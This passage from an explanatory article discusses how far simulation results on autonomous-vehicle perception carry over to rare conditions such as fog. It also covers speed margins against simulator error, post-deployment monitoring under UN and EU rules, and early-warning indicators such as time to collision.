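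The disagreement is about how far a validation result applies to conditions that nobody has checked. In dry daylight, developers have plenty of real drives to pair with simulated ones, and a result from one street probably applies to the next, so simulation can reasonably supply much of the evidence. In dense fog with a wet lidar cover, there may be no such pairs, and the fog and snow results in *S2R-Bench* show that a simulator can make conditions too easy for one sensor and possibly too harsh for another.

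But the second position has a similar problem, because road evidence is missing for the same rare conditions. If engineers cannot recreate such a condition on a track either, neither kind of evidence can support the claim. The developer then has to exclude the condition from the ODD or leave a margin large enough to cover the simulator's error.

Driving more slowly can provide such a margin. Suppose measurements in artificial fog show that simulated detection distances are up to 25 per cent too long. A car that detects a stopped vehicle at 40 metres in simulation might then detect it at only 32 metres in reality. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 35 metres to stop and could crash. At 18 metres per second it needs about 29 metres, so it would stop in time even with the largest error.

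A single simulated failure can refute a claim of safety if it recurs in a real car, but a simulated pass supports the claim only in conditions similar to those in which engineers have compared the simulator with reality.

### Monitoring after deployment

Some failures will escape both simulated and real tests, so regulators also require manufacturers to monitor cars in service. The UN rules require performance reports and a data recorder, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Under the EU's 2022 regulation, manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay. They have a month to report certain other problems, such as driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a safe stop. They must also show in a yearly report that the car performs consistently with its pre-launch assessment.

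Monitoring can reveal that a prediction from simulation was wrong. Suppose a simulator predicts that a car will fail in 1 per cent of its encounters with a condition, but the true rate is 5 per cent. A fleet that has four such encounters a week would record about five failures in six months instead of the predicted one. That would be strong evidence against the prediction, but road users would already have been exposed to those failures.

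The yearly EU reports may be too coarse to show this, because manufacturers normally give totals per hour or kilometre. If fog makes up 1 per cent of driving and starts with the same failure rate as other weather, tripling the failure rate in fog raises the overall rate by only 2 per cent. Manufacturers would have to report each degraded condition separately to make the change visible.

Crashes are also too rare to serve as the only warning. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the European Commission presented research in October 2026 on indicators that could reveal danger earlier. In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

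Such indicators can miss failures of perception itself. If a car never detects a pedestrian, it cannot calculate how close it came to her, and its records will show an uneventful drive. If it detects her late, engineers can trace her back through earlier recordings to work out when the car should have detected her. A radar echo with no matching camera detection is another sign of a possible miss. If every sensor misses the pedestrian, the manufacturer depends on reports from passengers, police or the pedestrian herself.

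Each late detection also gives engineers a real case to recreate in the simulator. If the simulated car detects the pedestrian in time, the simulation gave false confidence, and engineers can look for the cause it left out, such as water on the lens. But because monitoring mostly catches failures, engineers also have to recreate a random sample of foggy drives in which nothing went wrong before they use these cases to correct a failure rate.
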